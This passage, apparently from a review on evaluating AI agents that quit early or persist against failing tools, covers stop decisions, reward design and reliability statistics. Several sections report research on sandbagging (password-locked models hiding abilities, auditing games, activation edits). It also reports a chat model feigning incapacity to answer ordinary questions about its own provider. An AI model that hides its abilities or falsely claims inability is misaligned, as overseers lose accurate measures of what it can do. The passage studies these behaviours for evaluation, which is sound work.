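Agents also stopped early in the search experiment, although its main finding is about agents that carry on. Unaided, Qwen2.5-7B answered at 34% of the decisions that followed one or two failed results. On questions where the tool recovered after a single failure, it got 16% right. When the prompt gave it permission and stated the budget, it answered early only 4% of the time and got 41% of those questions right. The prompt contained nothing about the answers, so many of the original failures came from stopping too soon.

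The model may have stopped using the tool early because it trusted its memory too much. It was right that the results were useless, but when the researchers asked it to estimate its chances with a broken tool, it overestimated its chance of being right if it answered immediately. If so, it misjudged the odds, and a gap between judgement and action is not the obvious explanation for these stops.

More reasoning did not prevent early stops either. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of the questions where the tool never worked, compared with 11% with the mode off. That seems better when the tool stays broken, but when the tool recovered after two failures, the model answered before getting any real result on 47% of questions.

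ImpasseBench has a small but clear set of early stops. When the machine running the tools failed for only two calls, the agent in ten runs with the escalation tool handed the problem to a person without writing any code, and all ten runs failed the tests. Nine of these were among GPT-5.6 Terra's 102 runs with this fault. Terra's success on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, a drop of 13 out of 204 runs, and the nine handovers can explain at most nine of those 13. Terra's judgement was not recorded, so it may have thought the machine was permanently down, or it may have expected the machine to recover and handed over anyway.

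The closest parallel to not trying comes from single decisions about whether to use a tool. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, had four small models answer each question ten times without tools. If a model failed even once, they counted a tool as necessary for that model. They then offered the models a calculator for arithmetic. The two Llama models did not call it on about three quarters of the problems where they needed it.

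Cheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it needed the tool. In most of the mismatches they traced, the classifier was right and the model did the opposite. When they let the classifier control whether Llama-3.1-8B called the calculator, mismatches on new arithmetic problems fell from 38% to 15%. The model's internal activity therefore contained information that could improve its decisions about calling the tool. This does not show that the model knew when it needed the tool, because the classifier may have detected features of the problem, such as long multiplications, that the model never uses to assess itself.

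Researchers have shown agents persisting against their own stated judgements. A similar gap between judgement and action could plausibly explain why agents stop early, but this has not been shown. A direct test would record an agent's judgement just before it abandons a task it could still complete. In the sales task, evaluators would ask the agent about untried sources immediately before it apologises, repeat this across many runs, and count how often an agent that names the export still doesn't open it.

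### Is acting on a judgement a skill?

Someone who can see that a chess position is lost but never resigns does not lack chess ability. Similarly, one could argue that an agent that recognizes useless results but keeps searching does not lack the ability to stop. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the agent is able to stop in response to the evidence if, under some suitable conditions, it would reliably do so when it tried.

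Many of the models in ImpasseBench pass this test, because a new tool and an instruction were enough to change when they stopped. Qwen3-Coder 30B needed more support, since it handed over in only 20% of runs with lasting barriers even when it had the escalation tool. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the harness to watch for telling sequences of errors. When it found one, it added a partly completed report and a brief reminder to review what was still possible. On 102 new tasks, handovers under lasting barriers rose from 16% to 43%. When a script removed the blocker after a handover, the agent could resume, and the share of tasks it finally solved rose from 8% to 22%. The reminder relied on output that the model had already received, so the model could use the evidence once the harness had put it together.

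Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, by contrast, did not follow the stopping rule when the prompt stated it, and a running count did not help. They may lack the ability to stop based on their judgements, although the researchers tried only a handful of prompts.

General competence does not seem to make agents good at deciding when not to act. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gave 17 models paired tasks, one in which the agent should act and one in which it should not. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that did not. Gemini 3 Flash scored 92% and 44%. Trinh and colleagues found that training a model to ask better questions on database tasks also improved it on software tasks, and vice versa. This is consistent with deciding when to ask being partly a general skill, although the training may have improved both how well the model noticed missing information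 and its readiness to act.

### Whether side answers reveal what drives the agent

Asking a question in a scratch copy keeps it from affecting the agent's behaviour, but the wording can still influence the answer. If an evaluator asks whether the export might contain the March total, the question may remind an agent that had forgotten the file. The agent may then say yes, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it had known about the export and ignored it. Asking only whether the last result was useful reveals less.

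In the search experiment, agents often commented on a result in their ordinary reasoning. These comments agreed with their one-word answers to the side question at 87% to 96% of the points compared, depending on the model, so the answers mostly recorded judgements that the agents also expressed without being asked.

But an agent can judge a result useless and still have reason to continue, since the next search may work. Zhang and colleagues therefore also asked three models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered now. On a broken tool, Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances if it continued, so it may have persisted because it was acting on its own estimates. This explanation fits Llama-3.1-8B less well, because it answered at only 32 of the 595 decision points where its own estimates favoured answering.

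Qwen2.5-7B answered at 267 of 2,443 such decision points (11%). This rate is low partly because a run that uses its whole budget contributes up to seven decision points, while a run that answers at the second action contributes one. When the tool was broken throughout, the model answered about half the questions, so its estimates could have influenced far more than 11% of runs.

Self-reported probabilities may also come from a different process than the one that selects actions. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, tested this inside three open models that had to judge whether an action broke a policy and also choose what to do. They altered the models' internal activity in ways that strongly pushed the stated judgement towards blocking the action but hardly changed which action the models preferred. Adding a written verdict of "block" to the prompt changed that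 preference considerably.

If the same holds for judgements about whether to continue, a side answer could be accurate and still reveal little about why an agent stopped. Putting that answer back into the conversation might then change the agent's next action, although the running count in the search experiment shows that written judgements do not always have the intended effect. To test whether a belief affects the agent's actions, an evaluator can change the evidence behind it, for instance by unlocking the database before the third query, and see whether the agent's answer and action change together.

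## What changes when the model is trained further

Unlocking the database leaves the model unchanged, but evaluators with access to the model's weights can also fine-tune it, which means training it on further examples. Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes the agent from the sales task on five transcripts of unrelated work, such as booking a meeting room, in which an agent hits an error and finds another way. If the agent then reads the export and reports the March total, it could probably already add up sales figures, since the five transcripts can hardly have taught it to. If it needs thousands of transcripts of sales queries, the training may have created the ability.

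Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so a model that succeeds after fine-tuning is, strictly speaking, a different model from the one that gave up. Its success is evidence that the original model had the ability only if the training was too slight to have supplied it.

### Models with a hidden ability

To test whether fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities, researchers need models that they know have hidden abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For programming problems, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked model without using the password and compared its score with its score when given the password.

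On tasks with long answers, such as programming, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution. Demonstrations from one subject usually restored performance in other subjects too, even when each had its own password, which would be hard to explain if the demonstrations were teaching the model the material.

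But if fine-tuning fails to bring out an ability, the model may still have it. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the fine-tuned model often scored well below its score with the password, no matter how many demonstrations it was trained on.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming. It recovered much less in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model so weak that there were few correct answers to reinforce. Reinforcement learning has the same problem with an agent that always quits after the third error, because the agent never produces a recovery that training could reward. Training on demonstrations would be a better test for that agent.

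A password lock may also be easier to undo than an ordinary habit, since it can depend on one simple rule. In a toy experiment, small models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it through later fine-tuning.

### When a single example teaches too much

Fine-tuning is still the most widely used way to recover a hidden ability, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). Its main weakness as a test for hidden ability is that it can also improve models without one.

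In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and a second team tried to identify those two. Fine-tuning on one correct transcript always restored the hidden performance. But it also raised an honest model's score on difficult science questions by 10 percentage points, and the second team wrongly kept suspecting that model. Even with training allowed, the second team classified only two of the five models correctly.

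One example can teach a model everything a task requires. In the tic-tac-toe task, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the moves in the demonstration. A transcript of an agent finding the March figures in the shared folder would have the same effect in the sales task.

One of the two models hid its ability on security challenges that require tools. Its score rose by 13 points when it was given the password and by about 35 after training on one demonstration. Concealment therefore explains at most 13 of the 35 points. The model either learned the rest or had been falling short for reasons other than concealment. The investigators also kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test, which tends to inflate gains for every model.

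They also trained the models not to refuse requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most tasks got worse. By analogy, training an agent never to apologize might stop the apologies without getting it to open the export.

Another method changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that such an edit recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on eleven password-locked models. An edit fitted on school science questions also restored scores on a test of hazardous knowledge that those questions could not have taught. However, prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each produced underperformance with a different pattern of activity. A method that undoes a password lock may therefore fail on an agent that learned to quit in some other way.

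### Measuring how much the model learned

Scores before and after training do not separate revealing an ability from teaching it, because both can start and end at the same values. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the model absorbs along the way. If the model gives the right answer probability $p$, its loss on that example is $-\log_2 p$ bits. They record the loss $\ell_i$ on each training example before the model trains on it, then subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

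$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{final}},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $L_{\text{final}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new ones.

Suppose two models each train on 100 examples. Both start by giving the right answer a probability of 25% (a loss of 2 bits) and end at 87% (0.2 bits). If the first model's loss drops to 0.2 right after the first example, its EDL is 1.8 bits. If the second model's loss falls steadily over all 100 examples, its average loss is 1.1 bits and its EDL is 90 bits. This suggests that the first model already had the ability and the second had to learn it.

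A small figure is not proof, though. Donoway and colleagues show with toy models that one example can resolve many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind the data, and that learning the expected answer format causes a separate early drop.

Experiments on real models suggest that a little training can bring out an ability the model already has. *Bits That Count* reports that when the ability exists, a few bits from a single example can recover a large fraction of the model's best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, too few to store much new knowledge, recovered up to half of a performance gap.

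In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions restored much of the reasoning performance of a 32-billion-parameter model, but it helped the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions only slightly or made them worse. The solutions alone were evidently not enough to create the ability in the smaller models. But a larger model may learn more from each example, so the comparison does not rule out that the solutions taught it the ability.

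### Training an agent to recover

Most of these experiments concern answers to questions, but Chen and colleagues, who built the fault-injection software Bench2Robust, trained an agent to handle tool failures. They used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B with 937 retail customer-service tasks and tested it on 402 others. The model attempted each training task 16 times, with faults in half of the attempts. Early stages included only tasks where retrying could work. Later stages added tasks that required another tool, then impossible tasks, which made up 10% of the mix at first and 25% by the end.

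During training, the prompt also contained notes on recovery. These gave past recovery rates for each tool and error, listed substitute tools, and set rules such as retrying at least once. Chen and colleagues then tested the original and trained models with and without the notes.

| | No faults | Faults, standard tools | Faults, extra substitute tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
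| Original model with notes | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Trained model | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Trained model with notes | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

With the standard tools, training alone recovered 6.3 of the 44.2 points lost to faults. Success without faults hardly changed, so the model seems to have learned to handle faults better rather than to do retail tasks better in general. The notes alone recovered 16.8 points without any training, so the original model could already carry out many recoveries, although the notes supplied information as well as encouragement.

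Part of the gain from training may come from a bad habit of retrying calls after authorization errors. When both models had the notes, training added 10.2 points on authorization errors and 5.6 on timeouts. In this simulation, an authorization error was as likely as a timeout to clear on the next call, unless the software had blocked the tool for the whole run. Retrying could therefore help the agent here, but with a real service an authorization error usually means the agent lacks permission.

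Training on retail tasks helped little elsewhere. Success under faults rose by 2.7 points on airline tasks and by 1.5 points (three tasks) on a set of 200 function-calling tasks. On telecom tasks, the change was too small to distinguish from noise. The same nine kinds of fault appeared in training and testing, so the experiment covers new tasks and domains but not unfamiliar faults. It also used only one training run for each model, and another run might have given a different gain.

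### Did post-training make DeepSeek V3.1 more reliable?

Comparing two releases of a commercial model might show what training does at a much larger scale. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) reports that DeepSeek V3 scored 59.4% on KAMI, a benchmark of office tasks with files and databases, and that its successor V3.1 scored 92.2%. He attributes V3.1's reliability mainly to reinforcement learning during post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text.

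V3.1 recovered well from errors. When it tried to write a file into a folder that did not exist, it read the error, created the folder and carried on. It also investigated suspicious results, such as a total of zero. But Roig read 900 runs by three models, none of which was V3, so the paper does not show that V3 failed to recover from errors or gave up.

The two releases also differ in more than post-training. DeepSeek (2025) credits post-training for the better tool use, but its release note also lists 840 billion tokens of further pretraining on long texts and a new template for marking up conversations. According to DeepSeek's model card, about three quarters of that pretraining came in a phase for texts of 32,000 tokens, which is also the context limit KAMI set for these models. The template could matter too, since the position of an error message strongly affected some models in experiments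 by Woo and colleagues.

Post-training is still the most likely main cause. In DeepSeek's own tests against a later version of V3, the score for fixing real software bugs rose from 45.4% to 66.0%, while the score on a general knowledge test rose only from 90.5% to 91.8%. The claim about reinforcement learning in particular has much weaker support, and Roig acknowledges that he cannot trace behaviour to specific methods because training details are secret.

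A prompt can sometimes give a model the same habit that training would. IBM's much smaller Granite 4 Small often guessed the names of database tables. Telling it to examine the database's structure first raised its success on one task from 13 of 30 runs to all 30. If V3 mostly lacked such habits, a better prompt might have closed part of the gap.

### How rewards could produce each habit

In reinforcement learning, the reward sets the value of success ($V$) and the penalty for continuing ($c$) in the stopping rule $pV > c$. If an agent receives 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise, continuing is worthwhile at any chance of success, which favours over-persistence. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, stopping is better when five more calls would give only a 20% chance of finishing, because the penalties would total 0.25 and the expected reward would be 0.20. If an honest report of failure receives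 0.3 and further calls carry no penalty, stopping is better whenever the chance of success is below 30%.

These stops are correct under the training reward. They become early abandonment if the agent keeps the habit in work where calls use few resources or where no one rewards a report of failure.

Bench2Robust reduces the reward when a completed run takes more than 12 turns, but a run that finishes in 25 still earns 0.74, while an unfinished one earns at most 0.3, so the agent has little reason to quit. The penalty for repetition is harsher. A third identical call halves the reward and a fourth removes it, even though tools in the simulation could fail twice in a row, which sometimes made the third call the right one.

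| What training rewards or includes | Habit it could produce | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only for finished tasks | Over-persistence | The OpenAI incident cited in the Unfinished-Bench paper fits, but it was not a controlled comparison |
| Penalties for long runs or repeated calls | Early stops | Chen and colleagues use both penalties but do not isolate their effects |
| Reward for refusing or admitting failure | Early or justified stops | Chen and colleagues left this out for fear of premature stopping, so they did not test it |
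| Practice on impossible tasks | More handovers to a person | Handovers rose from 23.7% to 33.3% in Bench2Robust's training, without a control group |
| Imitation of a weaker model | Poor results despite an intact ability | Password-locked models confirm this, mostly for answers to questions |

The additional handovers could all have been correct, because up to a quarter of the later tasks were impossible. Chen and colleagues treat the increase as a check on the training, not as a measure of good judgement.

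Training can also cause unintended repetition. When Chen and colleagues removed a limit on how far the model could drift from its starting point, training collapsed within 25 to 30 rounds and the repetition rate passed 80%.

### The "learned incapacity" proposal

*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) suggests that rewarding a model for refusing could teach it to withhold abilities it still has. The evidence is one 86-turn conversation with a chat model. The model readily analysed outside companies, but when asked about its own provider or that provider's policies, it repeatedly replied that the function was unavailable or that it would need internal documents. Lee calls this pattern "learned incapacity", after learned helplessness in psychology. In Martin Seligman and Steven Maier's classic experiments, dogs that had received shocks they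 could not stop often made no attempt to escape later shocks, even when they could.

The two patterns look alike, but the learning conditions differ. Nothing the dogs did had affected the shocks. A model that earns more reward for refusing than for answering is in nearly the opposite position, because its choice determines the reward. Lee presents helplessness only as an analogy and makes no claim about the model's internal mechanism or the cause of its refusals. Some refusals could also result from the provider's instructions or a real lack of information.

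Lee also models the strength of refusal as $\sigma(\beta(A - C))$, where $A$ is the pressure from policies, $C$ is the model's competence, $\beta$ sets how sharply refusal responds to the difference, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve used earlier for ability. An increase in pressure strengthens refusal as much as an equal drop in competence, so you can't tell from a refusal alone which was responsible. Lee infers both pressure and competence from the conversation, including the responses that the formula describes, so the conversation is not an independent test of the formula.

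The conversation involved no tools and no series of failed calls, so it is weak evidence about agents that give up. An experiment closer to Seligman and Maier's would train two copies of an agent on the same number of tool failures. The first copy could clear each failure with a suitable response, while the second copy's failures would clear at the same times as the first copy's, whatever it did. If the second copy then gave up more often than the first on new tasks with recoverable faults, this would suggest that uncontrollable failures can teach an agent to stop trying.

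## How to test for the cause of a stop and report reliability

Most evaluators cannot retrain the agents they test, but they can copy a stopped run and try different kinds of help from the same point. If the agent in the sales task apologizes and stops after three "database is locked" errors, the evaluator can ask one copy to continue, explain the lock to another, and give a third a working database. Which copies find the March total is evidence of why the original run stopped. This works only if the agent stopped by itself and could still have reached the total.

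### Ruling out faults outside the agent

In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, the researchers discarded about 27% of the original runs because of infrastructure failures, which can include crashed sandboxes and lost connections to the model's provider. They kept runs that hit the time limit and graded the work the agent had done by then, and 11.8% of those runs passed. A timeout is therefore not always a failure, and it is not evidence that the agent gave up.

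The harness also affects how often runs time out. *ProbeAgent* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 timed out in 46% of its runs in one harness and 12% to 13% in three others.

Some harness errors are harder to see because the harness alters or drops the model's commands. *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes a harness that turned "scroll down by five clicks" into scrolling up by 600, and another that carried out only the first of several tool calls. An agent whose commands keep having the wrong effect might reasonably stop. The researchers found these errors by comparing the model's replies with the actions the harness carried out.

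Checking for possible causes in a fixed order keeps evaluators from blaming the agent too soon. In *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), one system builds a customer-support agent from a company's rules. The scoring software checks first for harness faults, then for mistakes by the builder, and only then for mistakes by the agent.

Excluding faulty runs can also distort comparisons between models. In *DAR* (2026), timeouts, crashes and unreadable outputs affected 12.1% of runs by open models and 0.7% of runs by closed ones, so discarding them all would mostly help the open models. *TerminalWorld* (2026) reports scores with and without runs where the harness failed before the agent could start, and counts timeouts as failures in both. If an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks and the harness fails this way on 12 others, the score is 50% with those 12 runs and 57% without them.

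The task itself may also cause the stop. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. An agent can also make a solvable task impossible, so the evaluator should run the checking program from the state in which the agent stopped.

### Making copies that can be compared

A useful copy of a run includes the conversation, the files and databases, and the remaining budget. In *RESCUE* (2026), a study of robots, the researchers also test the copying. They turn off random disturbances and trust a restored run's results only if it repeats what the original run did next.

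A language model may act differently each time it is run from the same point. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on real software bugs for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they used. Some variation remained even at the least random sampling setting. Evaluators can still check that the restored files and messages match the originals, but they need to run several copies with each kind of help.

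Some states cannot be rebuilt. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), which resumed failed runs of agents that operate a computer screen, retried a failed reconstruction up to three times and excluded the case if none succeeded. Evaluations should report such exclusions, because states that are hard to rebuild may also be hard to recover from.

### Four kinds of help

Each copy below receives the same request to continue, and three of them receive one further change.

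| Version | What changes in the sales task | What success suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral request | The harness replies "Continue." | The agent could go on with what it already had |
| Changed delivery | The reply also repeats the failed call and its error text, without advice | The agent could use the error once it appeared in a new place |
| Hint | The reply also says that another process has locked the database | The agent could recover once it knew the cause |
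| Clean tool | The database works from now on | The agent could do the task without the fault |

The changed delivery is a slightly harder test than the one by Woo and colleagues because the model has already apologized and must also reverse its own decision to stop. In their test, the model had not yet replied to the error when they moved it. An evaluator could avoid the added difficulty by making the copies just before the apology.

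The wording of a hint affects whether an agent recovers from a failed call. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026), agents told only that a missing permission or a rate limit had caused the failure ended their turn without a repair in at least 89% of trials. For missing permissions, naming the login tool raised recovery to 53%, compared with 28% for "Please re-authorize to continue." A hint that gives only the cause can therefore fail even when the agent could make the repair, but a hint that names the repair no longer tests whether the agent could have worked it out.

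Hints can also give away the answer. *Beyond Function Calling* reports that 54 of 1,250 candidate tasks for ToolBench-X failed a check that searched the prompts, tool descriptions, error messages and hints for the answer in several forms.

The evaluator should grade each copy by its result, not its closing message. In Anthropic's example, an agent writes that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the booking exists in the database.

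### Adding tasks that the agent should not finish

An agent that always keeps going would do well on all four versions. To catch this, the evaluator can copy each stopped run and make the task impossible in the copy. In the sales task, the agent never opened the shared folder, so she can delete the export and keep the database locked without changing anything the agent has seen. When told "Continue.", the agent should look for another source, find none and report that. It fails if it invents a total or repeats the query until its budget runs out.

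These copies come only from runs that stopped, so an agent that never stops would never be tested. The evaluator therefore also needs impossible tasks that the agent attempts from the start. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, produced 1,036 of these automatically. They ran three models on solvable tasks, found the tools that every successful run had used, and removed them. When people checked a sample of 283, they judged 94% to be truly impossible. (Three models using the same tool does not prove that no other route exists.)

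The nine models tested wrongly continued on 23.5% to 73.9% of these tasks on average. However, each model had to say whether the task was possible before starting it, so these figures do not measure how well agents stop partway through a task.

Matched pairs of tasks make it harder to score well by always acting or always stopping. In *AgentAbstain*, an agent gets credit for a pair only if it completes the possible version and declines the impossible or unsafe one. Always acting and always refusing both score zero, and choosing at random scores at most 25%. The top two models scored almost the same, with 59.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 59.4% for Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini was right more often on tasks it should complete (90.5%, compared with 76.5% for Claude), while Claude was right more often on tasks it should decline (79.0%, compared with 65.4% for Gemini).

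*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) also found that preventing agents from stopping too soon can make them continue needlessly. The study started agents from matched points, 66 where the work was incomplete and 66 where it was complete. With an ordinary control program, agents stopped too soon in 40 of the incomplete cases and never continued needlessly in the complete ones. When a language model reviewed the whole record before allowing a stop, agents stopped too soon in 18 incomplete cases but continued needlessly in 21 complete ones. A stricter program that checked the evidence behind each claim avoided both errors but added about one decision step per run. The test used made-up data and tools, so the program might do less well on real work.

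### What each pattern of results supports

| Pattern | Cause it supports | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The neutral request works, and the agent stops correctly on the impossible copy | A tendency to stop too soon | Whether it misjudged its chances or judged them correctly and didn't act |
| The neutral request works, but the agent also carries on in the impossible copy | A tendency to stop that the request overrides | Whether it can judge when continuing is worthwhile |
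| The neutral request fails and the changed delivery works | Sensitivity to where the error appears | Whether repeating the error also made it easier to notice |
| Only the hint and the clean tool work | A missing diagnosis | Whether the hint mainly told the agent that success was possible |
| Only the clean tool works | Difficulty getting round the fault | Whether a better hint would have worked |
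| Nothing works, but a new run with clean tools succeeds | Something in the old conversation holds the agent back | Whether the new run succeeded by luck |
| Nothing works, including new runs with clean tools | A limit of ability on this task | Whether the agent is failing on purpose |
| All four versions work about equally often, but not reliably | Inconsistent performance | Whether any kind of help matters |

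A success counts only if the agent stayed within the rules, since pressure to continue can lead it to break them.

Evaluators should leave some cases undecided. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026), which studies how to train agents after errors, compares continuing from an error with going back to undo it, giving both the same remaining budget. It calls an error recoverable if at least half of the continuations succeed. If at most a quarter succeed, but at least half succeed after going back, it classes the error as avoidable but not repairable. It labels all other errors "ambiguous". Evaluators of early stops could use similar cut-offs if they set them before seeing the results.

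### The 30 abandoned runs

In the earlier example, an agent abandoned 30 of 100 runs and solved 12 of them when made to continue. Suppose that the agent stopped after a failed tool call in all 30 runs, that no stop resulted from a crash, and that a checking program can finish every run from the point where the agent stopped. For each kind of help, the evaluator makes five copies of each run, or 150 copies. She counts a run as rescued if at least three of its five copies succeed. The numbers below are invented.

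| Version | Successful copies, of 150 | Runs rescued, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral request | 60 | 12 |
| Changed delivery | 72 | 15 |
| Hint | 102 | 21 |
| Clean tool | 123 | 25 |

Suppose also that every run rescued by one version is rescued by the versions below it in the table. Continuation alone then fixes 12 of the 30 stops. Another 3 need the error in a new place, and 6 need a diagnosis. In the other 9, the agent never gets past the fault, but it finishes 4 of them when the tool works. It fails the last 5 even with a working tool, so the original fault cannot be their only obstacle.

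The score with continuation stays at 61%, because counting runs that needed a diagnosis or a new delivery would give the agent credit for the evaluator's help.

The five copies matter because luck alone can produce a similar split. Suppose every version has the same 40% chance of success and the evaluator makes only one copy of each. On average, the neutral request succeeds in 12 of the 30 runs. The changed delivery then succeeds in about 7 of the remaining 18, the hint in about 4 more and the clean tool in about 3. Crediting each run to the mildest help that worked would suggest four different causes, when the differences are due to chance.

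### Testing the runs that did not stop

The evaluator should also give the same message and extra budget to the 70 runs that the agent did not abandon, since a second chance may help those too. Suppose the agent then corrects 3 of the 21 that had failed. Its recovery rate is 40% for abandoned runs and 14% for the other failures, a difference of 26 points. With so few runs, the 95% interval for that difference is about 0 to 46 points, so the message may not have helped abandoned runs any more than other failures.

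The test should also cover the 49 successful runs, because more work can damage a correct result. *Termination Lag* (2026) cites a study of coding agents in which later edits destroyed correct fixes. If the message causes the agent to ruin 2 of the 49 correct results, sending it after every run gives a score of 62% (49 + 12 + 3 − 2).

Evaluators can also test an agent's decision to continue. Zhang and colleagues returned to points where an agent had kept searching and told it to answer immediately, which showed whether stopping there would have been better.

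### How certain the comparison is

For 12 successes in 30 runs, the usual method of adding and subtracting about two standard errors gives a 95% interval of 22% to 58%. That method works badly for small samples. If none of the 30 runs had succeeded, it would give an interval of exactly zero to zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval,

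$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of runs and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. It gives 25% to 58% for 12 of 30 and 0% to 11% for none of 30.

The 150 copies do not count as 150 independent runs, because five copies of one stop share the same task and the same errors. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance of an average over $M$ tasks with $N$ attempts each as

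$$\text{Var}(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{E[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is a task's true chance of success and $\tau^2$ is the variance of $\rho$ between tasks. More attempts reduce only the second term. In their simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating all 400 attempts as separate tasks gave 2.5 points.

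The same formula applies to the 30 stops. Suppose 12 of them have a 90% chance of success after the neutral request and the other 18 have a 1 in 15 chance. The standard error of the recovered share is then 8.9 percentage points with one copy of each stop, 7.8 with five copies, and 7.5 with an unlimited number. Extra copies help to classify each stop, but a precise estimate of that share requires more stops. If several of the 30 come from the same task, the evaluator should treat them as a group.

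Each stop receives all four versions, so she can compare them within the same stop. McNemar's test does this using only the stops where two versions give different results. The hint rescues 9 runs that the neutral request does not, and the neutral request rescues none that the hint does not. If the two were equally effective, a split this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. The changed delivery rescues only 3 extra runs, and a 3–0 split would occur 25% of the time, so those 3 could easily be chance.

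Another mistake is to use the same attempts to choose the best kind of help and to report its success rate, which favours whichever kind was lucky. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) restarted GPT-5.6 models from 12 failed command-line tasks and told them to retry, check their work or hand over to another agent. They avoided the mistake by making eight attempts at each recovery action, using four to choose the best action and the other four to measure its success.

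With one attempt at each of three actions, separate repeats for GPT-5.6 Luna agreed on the best action 85.4% of the time, but the chosen action succeeded in only 1.4% of cases. The repeats agreed because all three actions had failed and so tied for best. Across three models, 487 of the 864 runs broke the test's protocol. A report that named only the best action would have hidden both the low success rate and the protocol violations.

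### Success in any attempt or in every attempt

If an agent has a probability $p$ of solving a task, and its attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

Pass@$k$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^$k$ is the chance that all of them do. If an agent solves a task 95% of the time when it keeps going but abandons 10% of its runs at random, its success rate falls to 85.5%.

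| | Never stops early | Stops early in 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 95% | 85.5% |
| At least one of five succeeds | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| All five succeed | 77% | 46% |
| All ten succeed | 60% | 21% |

A single early stop makes an agent fail pass^k, which requires all $k$ attempts to succeed, whereas pass@k usually needs only one run without an early stop. If the agent abandons a share $g$ of its runs, pass^k is multiplied by $(1-g)^k$. For $g = 0.1$, this factor is 0.59 for five attempts and 0.35 for ten. Two versions of an agent could have the same pass@5 even though one fails far more often for a company that runs the task every day.

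*ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that pass^k often differs from $p^k$, which assumes independent runs, because runs influence one another or share a cause. For instance, if a database is down for an hour, five runs made in that hour may all fail.

Evaluators should calculate both measures for each task and then average each across tasks. Suppose one agent solves every task 80% of the time, while another always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both average 80%, but pass^5 is 33% for the first and 80% for the second. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves. The tasks it solves only sometimes are a good place to look for avoidable stops.

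With $c$ successes in $n$ runs, the standard estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

*AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of 8 successes in 10 runs, for which pass@8 is 100% and pass^8 is 2.2%. It concludes that eight users in a row have only a 2.2% chance of a good experience, but ten runs are too few to support that figure. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance is $0.8^8$, or 17%. The pass^8 estimate is right on average, but it jumps from 2.2% for 8 successes to 20% for 9 and 100% for 10, so evaluators need many more runs than $k$.

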